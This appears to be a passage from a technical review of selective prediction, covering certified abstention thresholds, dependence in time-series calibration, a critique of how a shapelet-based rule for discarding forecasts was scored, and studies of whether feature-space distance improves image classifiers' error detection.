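*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) applies this procedure to a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs with 92.92% accuracy. The paper compares five scores, including entropy and the distance to the predicted class's centroid. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the ten classes, so a low value means a confident prediction. The centroid is computed only from correctly classified examples. Each score has 21 candidate thresholds and is tested with three sizes of calibration set, which gives 5 × 21 × 3 = 315 rules.

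With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% target, the chosen entropy rule accepted 846 images, and the model was wrong on 15 of them (1.8%). The corrected upper bound on the error rate is 4.03%, compared with about 2.7% without the correction. On the 10,000 test images, the rule accepted 84.82%, and the model was wrong on 2.05% of those. The best rule for centroid distance accepted only 61.96%.

The table gives the share of test images that the certified rules accepted:

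| Score and target | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, 5% | 70.84% | 80.56% | 84.82% |
| Centroid distance, 5% | None certified | None certified | 61.96% |
| Softmax confidence, entropy and distance combined, 5% | None certified | 67.67% | 80.61% |
| Entropy, 10% | 88.56% | 93.97% | 93.97% |
| Centroid distance, 10% | 71.82% | 84.98% | 89.33% |

With 250 images, the entropy rule accepted 178 without an error, just above the minimum of 171. A single error would have raised the minimum to 220. On the test set, the rule was wrong 0.65% of the time. At that rate, 178 images would be free of errors only about 31% of the time, so the 70.84% in the table involved some luck. Centroid distance was wrong on 2.24% of test images at 70% coverage, and at that rate 171 images would be free of errors only about 2% of the time.

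The 10% target is less informative because the network's error rate on all test images was 7.08%, so accepting every image would have met the target. The procedure still discarded at least 6% of the images because it allows for a calibration sample that is unrepresentative by chance.

Gogulapati used one dataset and trained one network once. The smaller calibration sets are also contained in the larger ones, so the results from the three sets are not independent. The sample sizes in the previous table follow from the mathematics and apply to any classifier, but the gap between entropy and distance may not hold for other classifiers.

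### Learn then Test and conformal risk control

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a general framework that includes this procedure. Each candidate threshold is tested against the hypothesis that its risk is above the target. The p-value is small if the calibration results would be surprising if the risk were that high. A correction for multiple tests then limits the probability of certifying even one unsafe threshold. Clopper–Pearson bounds with a Bonferroni correction are one way to do this.

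Fixed sequence testing, another option in the framework, often needs less data. The user orders the thresholds in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, tests each at the full 5% level and stops at the first one that fails. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The tests therefore need no further correction, and 59 error-free examples are enough for a 5% target. The first threshold must not be too strict, since one that accepts only 30 examples fails even with no errors and ends the search. In their ImageNet test, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 calibration examples.

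The framework also covers mean squared error. Angelopoulos and colleagues predicted household medical spending and used a second model to estimate the size of each prediction's error. They discarded the predictions with the largest estimated errors, using 3,946 calibration households to set the threshold. A distance could replace the second model's estimate.

When forecast errors can be large, such a guarantee requires many calibration forecasts. The tests that are exact for small samples require a maximum possible loss. Suppose the user caps squared errors at 20, wants a mean of at most 3.0 and observes a mean of 2.0 on the accepted calibration forecasts. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the cap, requires 600 independent accepted forecasts for 95% confidence, and the guarantee then applies to the capped error. Without a cap, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the central limit theorem,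 which is reliable only for large samples and may be a poor approximation when a few errors dominate the mean.

Conformal risk control is a related method with a weaker guarantee. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), it controls the expected value of a bounded loss that changes in only one direction as the threshold moves. Selective risk doesn't meet this condition because it can either rise or fall as coverage falls. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that the method instead certifies the expected loss over all inputs. If discarded predictions count as zero loss, an expected loss of 5% at 50% coverage means that 10% of the accepted predictions are wrong.

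Two later methods address selective risk directly. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives a bound from how much the choice of threshold changes when one calibration example is left out. *LEC* (2025) replaces the ratio with a linear constraint. An error rate of at most $\alpha$ among accepted predictions is equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}[s(x)\,(e - \alpha)] \le 0$$

where $s(x)$ is 1 for an accepted prediction and $e$ is 1 for a wrong one. *LEC* then chooses the threshold that keeps the most predictions. Its guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so a particular calibration set can still produce a threshold whose true error rate is above the target. Clopper–Pearson bounds limit the chance of this to 5%, and the higher confidence usually costs some coverage.

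### One threshold or one per prototype

A single threshold is appropriate only if a score means the same thing everywhere. Fischer and colleagues give a counterexample with five artificial clusters whose standard deviations range from 0.5 to 20. A relative-similarity threshold strict enough for a compact cluster would discard most of the points in a widely spread neighboring cluster. They instead give each prototype its own threshold, which applies to the inputs closer to that prototype than to any other.

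Finding the best combination is harder than finding one threshold. In each region, a stricter threshold discards more errors but also more correct predictions. Fischer and colleagues give an example with three regions, where the entries are the numbers of errors discarded:

| Correct predictions discarded in the region | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Region 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | – |
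| Region 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

If the user is willing to lose three correct predictions, losing one in each region discards 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 errors. Losing all three in region 3 discards 3 + 2 + 20 = 25. Checking every combination soon becomes impossible as the number of prototypes grows, so Fischer and colleagues use dynamic programming, which adds one region at a time:

$$\text{opt}_j(n) = \max_{0\le i\le n}\big[\text{opt}_{j-1}(n-i) + E_j(i)\big]$$

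Here $\text{opt}_j(n)$ is the largest number of errors that the first $j$ regions can discard while also discarding $n$ correct predictions, and $E_j(i)$ is the table entry for region $j$ and $i$ discarded correct predictions. The computer tries every way of dividing the $n$ correct predictions between region $j$ and the earlier regions, whose best results it has already stored.

The computing time grows with the square of the number of examples. Fischer and colleagues therefore also propose a greedy method, which repeatedly tightens the threshold that offers the largest immediate gain and takes time proportional to the number of examples. It can miss the best answer. In the example above, it discards 30 errors along with six correct predictions, while discarding three correct predictions in region 1 and three in region 3 would remove 31 errors. The two methods gave almost identical curves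 on real and artificial training data. Small differences appeared on two datasets, mostly where the rule discarded a large share of the data.

On separate test data, the benefit of local thresholds depended on the classifier. On the five clusters, they clearly improved two simpler models that use the same distance scale everywhere. They made little difference to a model that learns a separate distance matrix for each prototype, which already matched the best possible rule with one global threshold. The pattern was similar on real datasets. For adrenal tumours, local and global thresholds performed almost equally when the rule discarded up to 10% of cases, but local thresholds were more accurate when it discarded more.

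The shapelet rule could likewise give each shapelet its own threshold and discard a window that falls below any of them. This would help if some shapelets are close to almost every window. But each threshold would have to be set from the few failures that resemble its shapelet. Certification would also need more data. Five shapelets with 21 candidate thresholds each give about 4.1 million combinations, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them raises the minimum for a 5% target from 59 error-free examples to 356. Choosing one combination on the validation data and certifying only that one on the calibration set avoids this correction.

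### When calibration examples are not independent

All of these guarantees assume that the calibration examples and the future inputs are independent draws from the same source. Gogulapati notes that even CIFAR-10 can't confirm this, because the calibration images come from its training pool and the test images from its official test set. (Changes after deployment would break the assumption too.)

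The calibration examples must also not have been used to build the rule, or its accepted predictions will look safer than they are. Gogulapati used separate images to train the network, choose the training epoch, compute the centroids, set the candidate thresholds and certify them. If a time series is split this way, 608-value windows from adjacent parts share no values if they start at least 608 steps apart.

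Overlap within the calibration set is more damaging. Suppose a rule's accepted forecasts have a true failure rate of 10%. If failures were independent, 59 forecasts in a row would contain no failures only 0.2% of the time, so the rule would almost never pass a 5% target. Now suppose the windows are one step apart and failures come in episodes of 96 consecutive windows that start at random times. Then 59 consecutive windows would contain no failures about 84% of the time, so passing would be very weak evidence that the rule meets the target.

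The obvious remedy is to use only windows that don't overlap, but this requires much more data. At 80% coverage, getting 59 accepted windows takes about 74 windows in total, or five years of hourly data. The whole ETTh1 series, with 17,420 hourly values, contains only 28 non-overlapping windows, and the exchange-rate series contains 12. If only the horizons must not overlap, ten months of hourly data would be enough, but neighbouring windows would still share most of their context. Even windows that share no values can be related through seasons or long disturbances.

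A company that forecasts hundreds of series could get a larger sample by taking one window from each. This works only if the forecasts fail for separate reasons, which may not be true of shops in the same region because they share holidays and weather.

Statisticians also have corrections that keep the overlapping data. A block bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling blocks of consecutive observations. A long-run variance estimate widens the margin of error according to how strongly nearby observations are correlated. Both need a record much longer than the disturbances in it, and neither is exact for small samples.

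Xu and Lu (2026), in *StreamLTT*, change the quantity that the certificate covers. For each decision, they define the predictable risk as the expected loss given everything known just before the outcome. They certify the average of these risks over the observed stream. Losses may depend on each other in any way, because the difference between each loss and its predictable risk still averages zero given the past. For losses between 0 and $B$, this gives a valid p-value for any number of decisions $N$:

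$$p = \exp\left(-\frac{2N(\alpha - \hat R)^2}{B^2}\right)$$

where $\hat R$ is the observed average loss, provided it is below the target $\alpha$.

Xu and Lu tested this approach on seven forecasting datasets and seven kinds of error. Their main version replaces the formula above with a large-sample test that adapts to the variability of the losses. With a 10% limit on false certification, the riskiest policy it certified had a risk averaging 0.9 percentage points below the target, compared with 3.0 points for the ordinary method. It certified at least one unsafe policy in 9.0% of runs. The block bootstrap and long-run variance corrections hardly changed the ordinary method's result, which suggests that dependence was weak in these tests. The figures presumably also depend on a model of the conditional risks, which cannot be observed directly in real data.

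All forecasts in these tests were one step ahead, so each outcome arrived before the next decision. With a horizon of 96, the outcome of one window is still incomplete when the next 95 forecasts are due, so the argument applies only if forecasts are spaced 96 steps apart. The certificate covers the average loss over all decisions in the stream so far, not selective risk or future loss.

The linear constraint in *LEC* offers a way to adapt the method to selective risk, though Xu and Lu do not try it. The user would treat $s(x)(e-\alpha)$ as the loss, which has a range of 1, and test whether its average is below zero. With 80% coverage, an observed error rate of 2% and a target of 5%, the formula requires 2,601 forecasts for 95% confidence. That is 108 days of hourly one-step-ahead forecasts, or more than 28 years of non-overlapping four-day forecasts.

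## What the shapelet rule achieved on six forecasting datasets

A drop percentage sets how many forecasts the shapelet rule discards but does not guarantee the quality of the rest, so the rule has to be judged on test results. So far, these come from a single experiment by Tomar and colleagues, reported in a paper accepted by a workshop at the AAAI-26 conference. There seems to be no later version, public code or independent replication.

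### The experiment and its headline figures

The forecaster was TTM, which has 1 million to 36 million parameters depending on the version, according to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*. It received 512 values and forecast the next 96 for one series from each of six public datasets. ETTh1 and ETTh2 are hourly records from two electricity transformers in China, and ETTm1 and ETTm2 are the 15-minute versions. The other two datasets are hourly Traffic data and daily exchange rates. The 96 forecast values cover one day for ETTm1 and ETTm2, four days for the hourly datasets, and more than three months for the exchange rates.

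The main results use $\delta = 2$, a drop percentage of 20% and three random seeds. Tomar and colleagues used four baselines: the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, each with every forecast kept and with 20% of forecasts discarded at random.

In the reported results, the shapelet rule reduced the error by an average of 22.17% for the zero-shot model and 22.62% for the fine-tuned one. The largest improvements over random discarding were 21.41% and 21.43%, both on the exchange-rate dataset.

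### Counting a discarded forecast as a perfect one

The two averages look much better than they are because of the zero-error scoring shown earlier with ten invented forecasts. For $N$ test forecasts with errors $e_i$, where $s_i$ is 1 for a kept forecast and 0 for a discarded one, the reported error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i e_i = \text{coverage} \times \text{selective risk}$$

The reported reduction of 22.17% is therefore only about two percentage points better than the 20% expected from random discarding.

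The random baseline confirms that the reported errors count discarded forecasts as zero. On the exchange rates, the fine-tuned model had an error of 0.0776 with nothing discarded, and the rule's reported error was 0.0484. If 0.0484 is 21.43% below the result for random discarding, that result was about 0.0616, or 20.6% below 0.0776. This is close to the 20% drop expected from setting a random 20% of the errors to zero. Dividing the rule's reported error by 0.8 gives 0.0605, the mean error of the forecasts that the user would receive.

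Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call the zero-error score generalized risk. For a classifier, it is the probability that a prediction is both wrong and accepted. They consider selective risk the right measure at one fixed threshold, for example to tell a patient how often accepted diagnoses are wrong. To compare confidence scores over all thresholds, they prefer the area under the generalized-risk curve, because AURC gives too much weight to errors among the most confident predictions. Replacing AURC with this area changed the ranking of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets.

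That argument applies only to comparisons between rules. In a comparison with the original model, counting each discard as zero error would give a perfect score to a rule that discarded everything. This scoring would make sense only if someone replaced each discarded forecast with a perfect one at no cost.

Other work on selective forecasting leaves discarded forecasts out of the average error. Inácio and colleagues do this, so the error in their experiments stays almost flat as coverage falls under random discarding. *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time-series Forecasting* (2026) likewise averages the squared error over accepted time steps.

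Counting discarded forecasts as zero error can make a method look helpful when it actually keeps the worse forecasts. In *Structure-Aware Graph Abstention for Reliable Selective Forecasting*, Xie and Alsinglawi (2026) tested the Time-Energy Model, an existing method that learns a confidence score for each forecast. On ETTm1, with the PatchTST forecaster, keeping the half of the forecasts with the best scores raised the mean error from 0.3601 to 0.4003, an increase of 11%. If the discarded half had counted as zero error, the mean over all forecasts would have been 0.2002, an apparent improvement of 44%.

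### The error of the forecasts that remain

For the zero-shot model, dividing by 0.8 gives the following results. Tomar and colleagues do not report the last two columns, which are calculated from their figures.

| Dataset | Error reduction with discards counted as zero | Change in mean error of kept forecasts | Mean error of discarded forecasts (all forecasts = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 16% | +4.7% | 0.81 |
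| ETTh2 | 23% | −4.1% | 1.16 |
| ETTm1 | 20% | +0.5% | 0.98 |
| ETTm2 | 16% | +5.2% | 0.79 |
| Exchange rates | 38% | −22.2% | 1.89 |
| Traffic | 20% | −0.4% | 1.02 |
| Average | 22% | −2.7% | 1.11 |

The average improvement was 2.7%, and it came almost entirely from the exchange-rate dataset. Over the other five datasets, the mean error of the kept forecasts rose by an average of 1.2%. On ETTh1 and ETTm2, the discarded forecasts had errors about a fifth lower than average, so discarding at random would have worked better. On ETTm1 and Traffic, the rule did about as well as random discarding.

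For the fine-tuned model, the stated average of 22.62% doesn't match the results for the individual datasets, which average about 21.4%. That corresponds to an improvement of just under 2% in the kept forecasts. The exchange-rate dataset again accounts for all of this improvement, with a 22.0% reduction in error. On ETTh1, the error of the kept forecasts rose by 7.9%, from 0.0512 to 0.0553.

Fine-tuning and selection helped on different datasets. On Traffic, fine-tuning cut the error by a third, while discarding a fifth of the forecasts lowered the error on the rest by less than 1%. On the exchange rates, fine-tuning cut the error by only 2%, from 0.0790 to 0.0776. The failure patterns come from the zero-shot model, and this small change may explain why they still worked on the exchange rates after fine-tuning. On Traffic, the patterns were of little use even for the zero-shot model, so the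 results can't show whether fine-tuning made them outdated.

### Discarding between 10% and 50%

Tomar and colleagues also varied the drop percentage for the fine-tuned model and found that the error fell steadily on every dataset as the rule discarded more. With their scoring, it could hardly do anything else. Dividing by the coverage again gives the mean error of the kept forecasts:

| Dataset | 10% discarded | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
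|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.0536 | 0.0553 | 0.0571 | 0.0573 | 0.0624 |
| ETTh2 | 0.1251 | 0.1240 | 0.1246 | 0.1263 | 0.1308 |
| ETTm1 | 0.0281 | 0.0269 | 0.0279 | 0.0275 | 0.0266 |
| ETTm2 | 0.0674 | 0.0694 | 0.0691 | 0.0688 | 0.0682 |
| Exchange rates | 0.0691 | 0.0605 | 0.0536 | 0.0488 | 0.0532 |
| Traffic | 0.1146 | 0.1166 | 0.1124 | 0.1115 | 0.1134 |

On the exchange rates, the error falls from 0.0776 with nothing discarded to 0.0488 with 40% discarded, a reduction of 37%. On ETTh1, the error rises at every step, and with 50% discarded it is 22% higher than with nothing discarded. On Traffic, it falls slightly, by 4.9% with 40% discarded. The two 15-minute datasets show no clear trend.

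The reported figures also give the mean error of each successive tenth of the forecasts, because a rule that ranks by distance discards the same first tenth whether it discards 20% or 50% in total. On the exchange rates, for example, discarding the first tenth lowers the reported error from 0.0776 to 0.0622. The mean error of those forecasts was ten times the difference, or 0.154.

| Forecasts, closest to a failure pattern first | Exchange rates | ETTh1 |
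|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 0.154 | 0.030 |
| Second tenth | 0.138 | 0.040 |
| Third tenth | 0.109 | 0.042 |
| Fourth tenth | 0.082 | 0.056 |
| Fifth tenth | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| Remaining half | 0.053 | 0.062 |
| All | 0.078 | 0.051 |

The ranking worked well for the first four tenths of the exchange-rate forecasts. The fifth tenth contained unusually good forecasts, so the error of the remaining forecasts rises again when 50% are removed.

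On ETTh1, the windows most similar to past failures led to some of the best forecasts, which is nearly the reverse of the order the rule relies on. Tomar and colleagues attribute the error peaks that the rule missed there to distribution shift, but a shift that only introduced new kinds of failure would not make windows close to the old patterns safer than average. Those patterns may always have been common before good forecasts, which the learning procedure doesn't check. Before relying on the rule, a user could learn the patterns on the first part of the validation period and check that the windows discarded in a later part have above-average errors.

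### Closer matches did not mean larger gains

For each dataset, Tomar and colleagues plot one discarded window that closely matches a shapelet and one kept window that matches poorly. Unlike the raw distances, their ratio doesn't depend on the shapelet's length, so it can be compared between datasets. Since $d^2 = 2q(1-\rho)$, the squared ratio is

$$\left(\frac{d_{\text{kept}}}{d_{\text{discarded}}}\right)^2 = \frac{1-\rho_{\text{kept}}}{1-\rho_{\text{discarded}}}$$

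which measures how much further the kept window is from a perfect correlation. The table lists the datasets by this ratio:

| Dataset | Distance of discarded window | Distance of kept window | Squared ratio | Change in error of kept forecasts (zero-shot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 5.47 | 7.86 | 2.1 | +4.7% |
| Traffic | 1.43 | 2.18 | 2.3 | −0.4% |
| Exchange rates | 4.46 | 7.44 | 2.8 | −22.2% |
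| ETTh2 | 2.78 | 6.16 | 4.9 | −4.1% |
| ETTm1 | 2.23 | 7.67 | 11.8 | +0.5% |
| ETTm2 | 1.27 | 7.38 | 33.8 | +5.2% |

On Traffic, even the poor match is close. If the shapelet had 16 values, the correlation would be 0.94 for the better match and 0.85 for the poor one, and a longer shapelet would make both higher. The shape may be part of the ordinary daily cycle, in which case the rule has little basis for telling good forecasts from bad ones.

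On ETTm1 and ETTm2, the rule very clearly separated windows that contain the shape from those that don't, but it gained nothing because the windows with the shape did not lead to worse forecasts. The separation was clearest on ETTm2, where the rule did worst.

This weakens one of the main arguments for the rule, that it gives a visible reason for each discard. A planner can see on the chart that the shapelet fits the window. But the ETTm2 chart would look more convincing than the exchange-rate chart, even though discarding on that basis made the ETTm2 forecasts worse on average. The chart would be more useful if it also showed how often earlier windows with the same shape had led to large errors.

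### Sensitivity to the error cut-off

Tomar and colleagues varied $\delta$ on two datasets, again with the fine-tuned model and 20% discarded. Divided by 0.8, their results are:

| $\delta$ | Exchange rates, error of kept forecasts | Change from keeping everything | ETTh2, error of kept forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0658 | −15.3% | 0.1266 |
| 1.5 | 0.0645 | −16.9% | 0.1300 |
| 2.0 | 0.0605 | −22.0% | 0.1240 |
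| 2.5 | 0.0645 | −16.9% | 0.1285 |
| 3.0 | 0.0634 | −18.3% | 0.1271 |

Every value of $\delta$ tested improves the exchange-rate results, but the size of the improvement is less certain. The main experiments use $\delta = 2$, which is the best value on both datasets, and the other four values give improvements of only 15% to 18%. If the test results influenced the choice of $\delta$, the improvement reported for $\delta = 2$ is too high.

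These results don't support the idea that a high cut-off leaves too few failures to learn from and so misses some patterns, though Tomar and colleagues say they do. On the exchange rates, $\delta = 3$ gives a lower error than 1.0, 1.5 or 2.5, and on ETTh2 the results for 1.0 and 3.0 are almost identical. The variation looks more like noise than a trend. On ETTh2, the worst setting has an error 4.8% higher than the best, which is more than the 4.1% gain on that dataset with the zero-shot model.

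### How far to trust the exchange-rate result

The strongest evidence for the rule is that it substantially improved the exchange-rate forecasts, before and after fine-tuning, at every drop percentage and with every cut-off. A random baseline would be unlikely to do that repeatedly. But these tests all use the same series and test period, so they are not independent confirmations.

If the last fifth of the series is the test set, as is common, it contains about 1,500 days, or roughly 1,400 overlapping windows but only 15 horizons that do not overlap. The rule would discard about 280 windows, and Tomar and colleagues say it caught a cluster of error peaks in 2016. One or two long episodes could account for most of the gain. Using three random seeds doesn't rule this out, because the seeds change how the model and the patterns are learned but not the test period. The paper also reports no spread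 across the seeds, so it is unclear whether the small differences on the other datasets are larger than the variation between runs.

The paper also does not report how much improvement was possible. Inácio and colleagues measure this using a rule with perfect hindsight. On monthly tourism data, discarding 20% of the forecasts with their method reduced the percentage error of the rest from 0.288 to 0.249. Perfect hindsight would have reduced it to 0.214, so their method achieved just over half of the possible gain. Without the same figure for ETTm1, we can't tell whether a result near zero means that the shapelets missed the bad forecasts or that few forecasts were unusually bad.

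Results from other methods suggest that bad forecasts are easier to detect on some datasets than on others. Xie and Alsinglawi score a forecast by whether related series, such as the different measurements from one transformer, move together as they usually do. At 70% coverage on ETTm1, their method changed the error of the kept forecasts by between −4.2% and +2.9%, depending on the forecaster, so large gains may be hard to find there. On ETTh1, it reduced the error by about 5% to 7% with all four forecasters. Some bad ETTh1 forecasts were evidently detectable, at least by a method that uses all seven series and trains its score together with the forecaster.

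Tomar and colleagues compare their rule only with random discarding and no discarding, not with *FiTEM*, a closer competitor by Brusokas, Tirupathi and Pedersen. *FiTEM* adds a small network to a pretrained forecaster and trains it on 5% or 20% of the target data to produce a confidence score. Tirupathi also co-wrote the shapelet paper, and both papers use the ETTh1, ETTh2 and exchange-rate datasets. With an unadapted forecaster called TimerXL, one version of FiTEM kept 79.7% of the forecasts and reduced their error by 2.9% on average. On the same three datasets, the shapelet rule reduced error by 7.2% on average at 80% coverage.

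This comparison is too rough to show that the shapelets work better. The forecasters differ, FiTEM's horizon is 48 values instead of 96, and Brusokas and colleagues report the second-best of three runs. With a fine-tuned TimerXL, FiTEM reduced the error by 20.9%, but it kept only 69.0% of the forecasts. A fair test would run both methods on the same forecasts at the same coverage.

Such a test should also set the thresholds in advance instead of ranking the whole test set. Brusokas and colleagues set thresholds in advance to reach 90% coverage, but actual coverage ranged from 66.2% to 98.0%. When Xie and Alsinglawi set a threshold on ETTm2 validation data to keep half of the forecasts, it rejected every test forecast from three of the four forecasters. The shapelet rule's distances could also shift between the validation and test periods, so its results at exactly 80% coverage don't show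 how many forecasts it would discard in live use.

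## Whether distance adds to other signs of error

Tomar and colleagues compared distance only with random discarding, which is a weak baseline because many models already output a sign of error. Softmax confidence, for example, takes almost no computation and needs no stored patterns. Distance is worth using only if it ranks predictions better than such a signal, or improves the ranking when combined with it. Two recent studies of image classifiers reach opposite conclusions.

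### A test in which distance made the ranking worse

Gogulapati compared five scores on the CIFAR-10 network from the audit with 315 rules. The distance score is how far an image lies from the average of its predicted class, after each of the network's 512 features is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The averages come from 931 correctly classified images that the network had not trained on. Two of the other scores are logistic regressions, which estimate the probability of an error from a weighted sum of several signals. Gogulapati fitted their weights on another 1,000 images, of which the network misclassified 76.

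The last four columns give the number of misclassified images among those accepted from the 10,000 test images:

| Score | AUROC | AURC × 100 | 50% coverage | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.923 | 0.860 | 8 | 43 | 98 | 283 |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 0.857 | 8 | 43 | 98 | 281 |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.924 | 0.856 | 8 | 43 | 99 | 282 |
| Confidence, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 1.357 | 34 | 111 | 171 | 286 |
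| Centroid distance | 0.822 | 1.845 | 48 | 157 | 269 | 461 |

The network misclassified 708 test images, so a random half of the test set would contain about 354 errors. The half ranked most trustworthy by distance alone contained 48, which shows that distance carries information about errors. But adding distance to confidence and entropy raised the number of errors in the most trusted half from 8 to 34. The difference almost disappeared at 90% coverage, so adding distance did the most harm at strict thresholds, which people use when errors have serious consequences.

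Resampling the test images gave a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.049 for the drop in AUROC, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain the drop. The interval doesn't cover differences between training runs, and Gogulapati trained the network only once.

Gogulapati suggests three explanations but tests none of them. The first is that distance repeats the information in confidence, because a well-trained network may be confident mainly about images close to a class average. This can't be the whole explanation, because a redundant signal would leave the ranking roughly unchanged instead of quadrupling the errors. The rank correlation between distance and confidence was also only about 0.39.

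The second explanation, the way the regression combines the signals, is more convincing. Logistic regression is fitted to estimate probabilities rather than to rank images, and most confidence values are close to 1. On the fitting images, their mean was 0.981 and their standard deviation 0.074. Two images with confidences of 0.9999 and 0.99 are therefore only 0.13 standard deviations apart, although the second would be a hundred times as likely to be wrong if the confidences were calibrated. An ordinary difference in distance can outweigh that gap and reorder the most confident images. The estimated probabilities were about equally accurate with and without distance (mean squared errors of 0.0535 and 0.0533), so the regression could rank the images much less accurately without its probabilities getting noticeably worse.

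Finally, the distance may be too simple, since it ignores correlations between features and treats every class as a single cluster. Gogulapati notes that a full Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance might do better, and limits the conclusion to this distance on this network. This is one small study with ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so it provides no evidence about shifted data.

### Measuring what confidence leaves out

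*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) found that adding distance almost never makes error detection worse if the distance is computed on the right part of the feature vector and given a suitable weight. Their method, CANARY, adds such a distance to softmax confidence.

Shin and Kim start from the fact that confidence is a single number computed from hundreds of features. When the features change slightly, only movement in one direction changes the confidence appreciably. ViT-B/16, an image classifier with 768 features, has 767 other directions at right angles to that one. Two images can therefore have the same confidence but very different features. Shin and Kim acknowledge that this leaves room for extra information but does not show that the information helps to detect errors.

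Suppose a network has two features and its confidence depends only on the first. Images with feature values (3, 0) and (3, 5) get the same confidence. If the second feature is close to 0 in nearly all correctly classified images of the predicted class, the prediction for (3, 5) is suspect. But if the first feature varies much more than the second, an ordinary distance gives mostly the same information as the confidence. Removing the first feature before measuring distance avoids this.

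Shin and Kim varied how they measured distance. Comparing an image with its predicted class instead of the whole training set improved the AUROC of distance alone by 5.6 percentage points. When they added confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, because confidence already captured most of what the class comparison contributed.

CANARY has five steps:

1. It runs the frozen classifier on its training images and keeps the feature vectors of those it classified correctly.
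2. It finds the directions in which these vectors vary most and removes the first 512. The remainder, called the residual, has 256 dimensions in ViT-B/16.
3. For a new image, it measures the distance from the image's residual to the 100th-closest stored residual of the predicted class.
4. It converts the distance and the confidence to percentiles, using correctly classified validation images. The distance percentile $s_r$ is the share of those images with a larger distance, and the confidence percentile $s_m$ is essentially the share with a lower confidence.
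5. It combines the two percentiles in one score, where higher is safer:

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

The weight $w$ is the value that gives the best AUROC on ordinary validation images, and it stays the same for all shifted data. CANARY is a success rule because it uses failures only to choose $w$ and does not store them.

Three invented images show the effect of the weight:

| Image | $s_m$ | $s_r$ | Score with $w = 0.95$ | Score with $w = 0.70$ |
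|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, typical residual | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Slightly higher confidence, unusual residual | 0.55 | 0.02 | −0.76 | −1.59 |
| High confidence, unusual residual | 0.90 | 0.02 | −0.30 | −1.25 |

With $w = 0.95$, the second image falls just below the first because of its unusual residual, but the third stays well above both. With $w = 0.70$, both images with unusual residuals fall well below the first. An image further from its class than every validation image would have $s_r = 0$, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the software needs to set a small positive minimum for $s_r$.

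### The size of the gains

Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet classifiers on 77 shifted test sets each. Seventy-five of the sets use one of 15 kinds of corruption at one of five strengths, and the other two are ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The main measure was excess AURC, which is the AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking. CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 cases. By AUROC, it did so in 379 cases, and its largest loss was 0.0002.

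These are far from 385 independent tests, because 375 of them use corrupted photographs that differ only in the kind and strength of corruption. Many of the improvements are also tiny. The table lists the classifiers by how well confidence alone ranks ordinary images:

| Classifier | AUROC of confidence, ordinary images | Weight of distance, $1-w$ | AUROC of confidence, shifted images | AUROC of CANARY, shifted images | Reduction in excess AURC |
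|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.05 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.05 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 1.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.20 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 7.3% |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.20 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 10.2% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.30 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 10.9% |

The gain was largest on the renditions in ImageNet-R. There CANARY cut EfficientNet-B4's excess AURC by 22%, but ViT-B/16's by only 1%.

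The gains shrink as confidence gets better, a pattern that Shin and Kim call the headroom law. A better ranking leaves fewer mistakes for distance to correct, but that can't explain the size of the effect. On ordinary images, ViT-B/16's confidence puts 12.2% of failure-success pairs in the wrong order and EfficientNet-B4's puts 15.2%, only a quarter more. Yet EfficientNet-B4's gain in AUROC on shifted images was 11 times as large as ViT-B/16's. The weaker confidence scores probably also leave out more of the useful information in the features.

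Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in their fine-tuning. The version with the better confidence ranking gained 0.08 percentage points, and the other gained 0.42. They conclude that the quality of the confidence score determines the size of the gain. The comparison rules out architecture as the cause, but fine-tuning changes the features as well as the confidence, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

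Distance alone was much less reliable. For ViT-B/16 on shifted images, an ordinary nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.49 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.42, both worse than chance. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.81 on ConvNeXt-B, so a score that works well on one network may not work well on another. The best distance score on ViT-B/16 was the trust score of Jiang and colleagues, at 0.83, which was still lower than the AUROC of confidence.

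One of the exceptions was on ObjectNet, where a variant called relative Mahalanobis distance scored 0.822 with Swin-B, compared with 0.794 for confidence and 0.809 for CANARY. This variant takes an image's distance to the closest class and subtracts its distance to the average of the whole training set, which removes the part of the distance that comes from the image being unusual for every class.

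### Why the two studies disagree

The studies combine their signals differently. If distance is useless, CANARY can give it a weight of zero and rely on confidence. Gogulapati's regression could also have given distance a weight of zero, but its weights were set to fit probabilities, and distance improved that fit on the images used for fitting.

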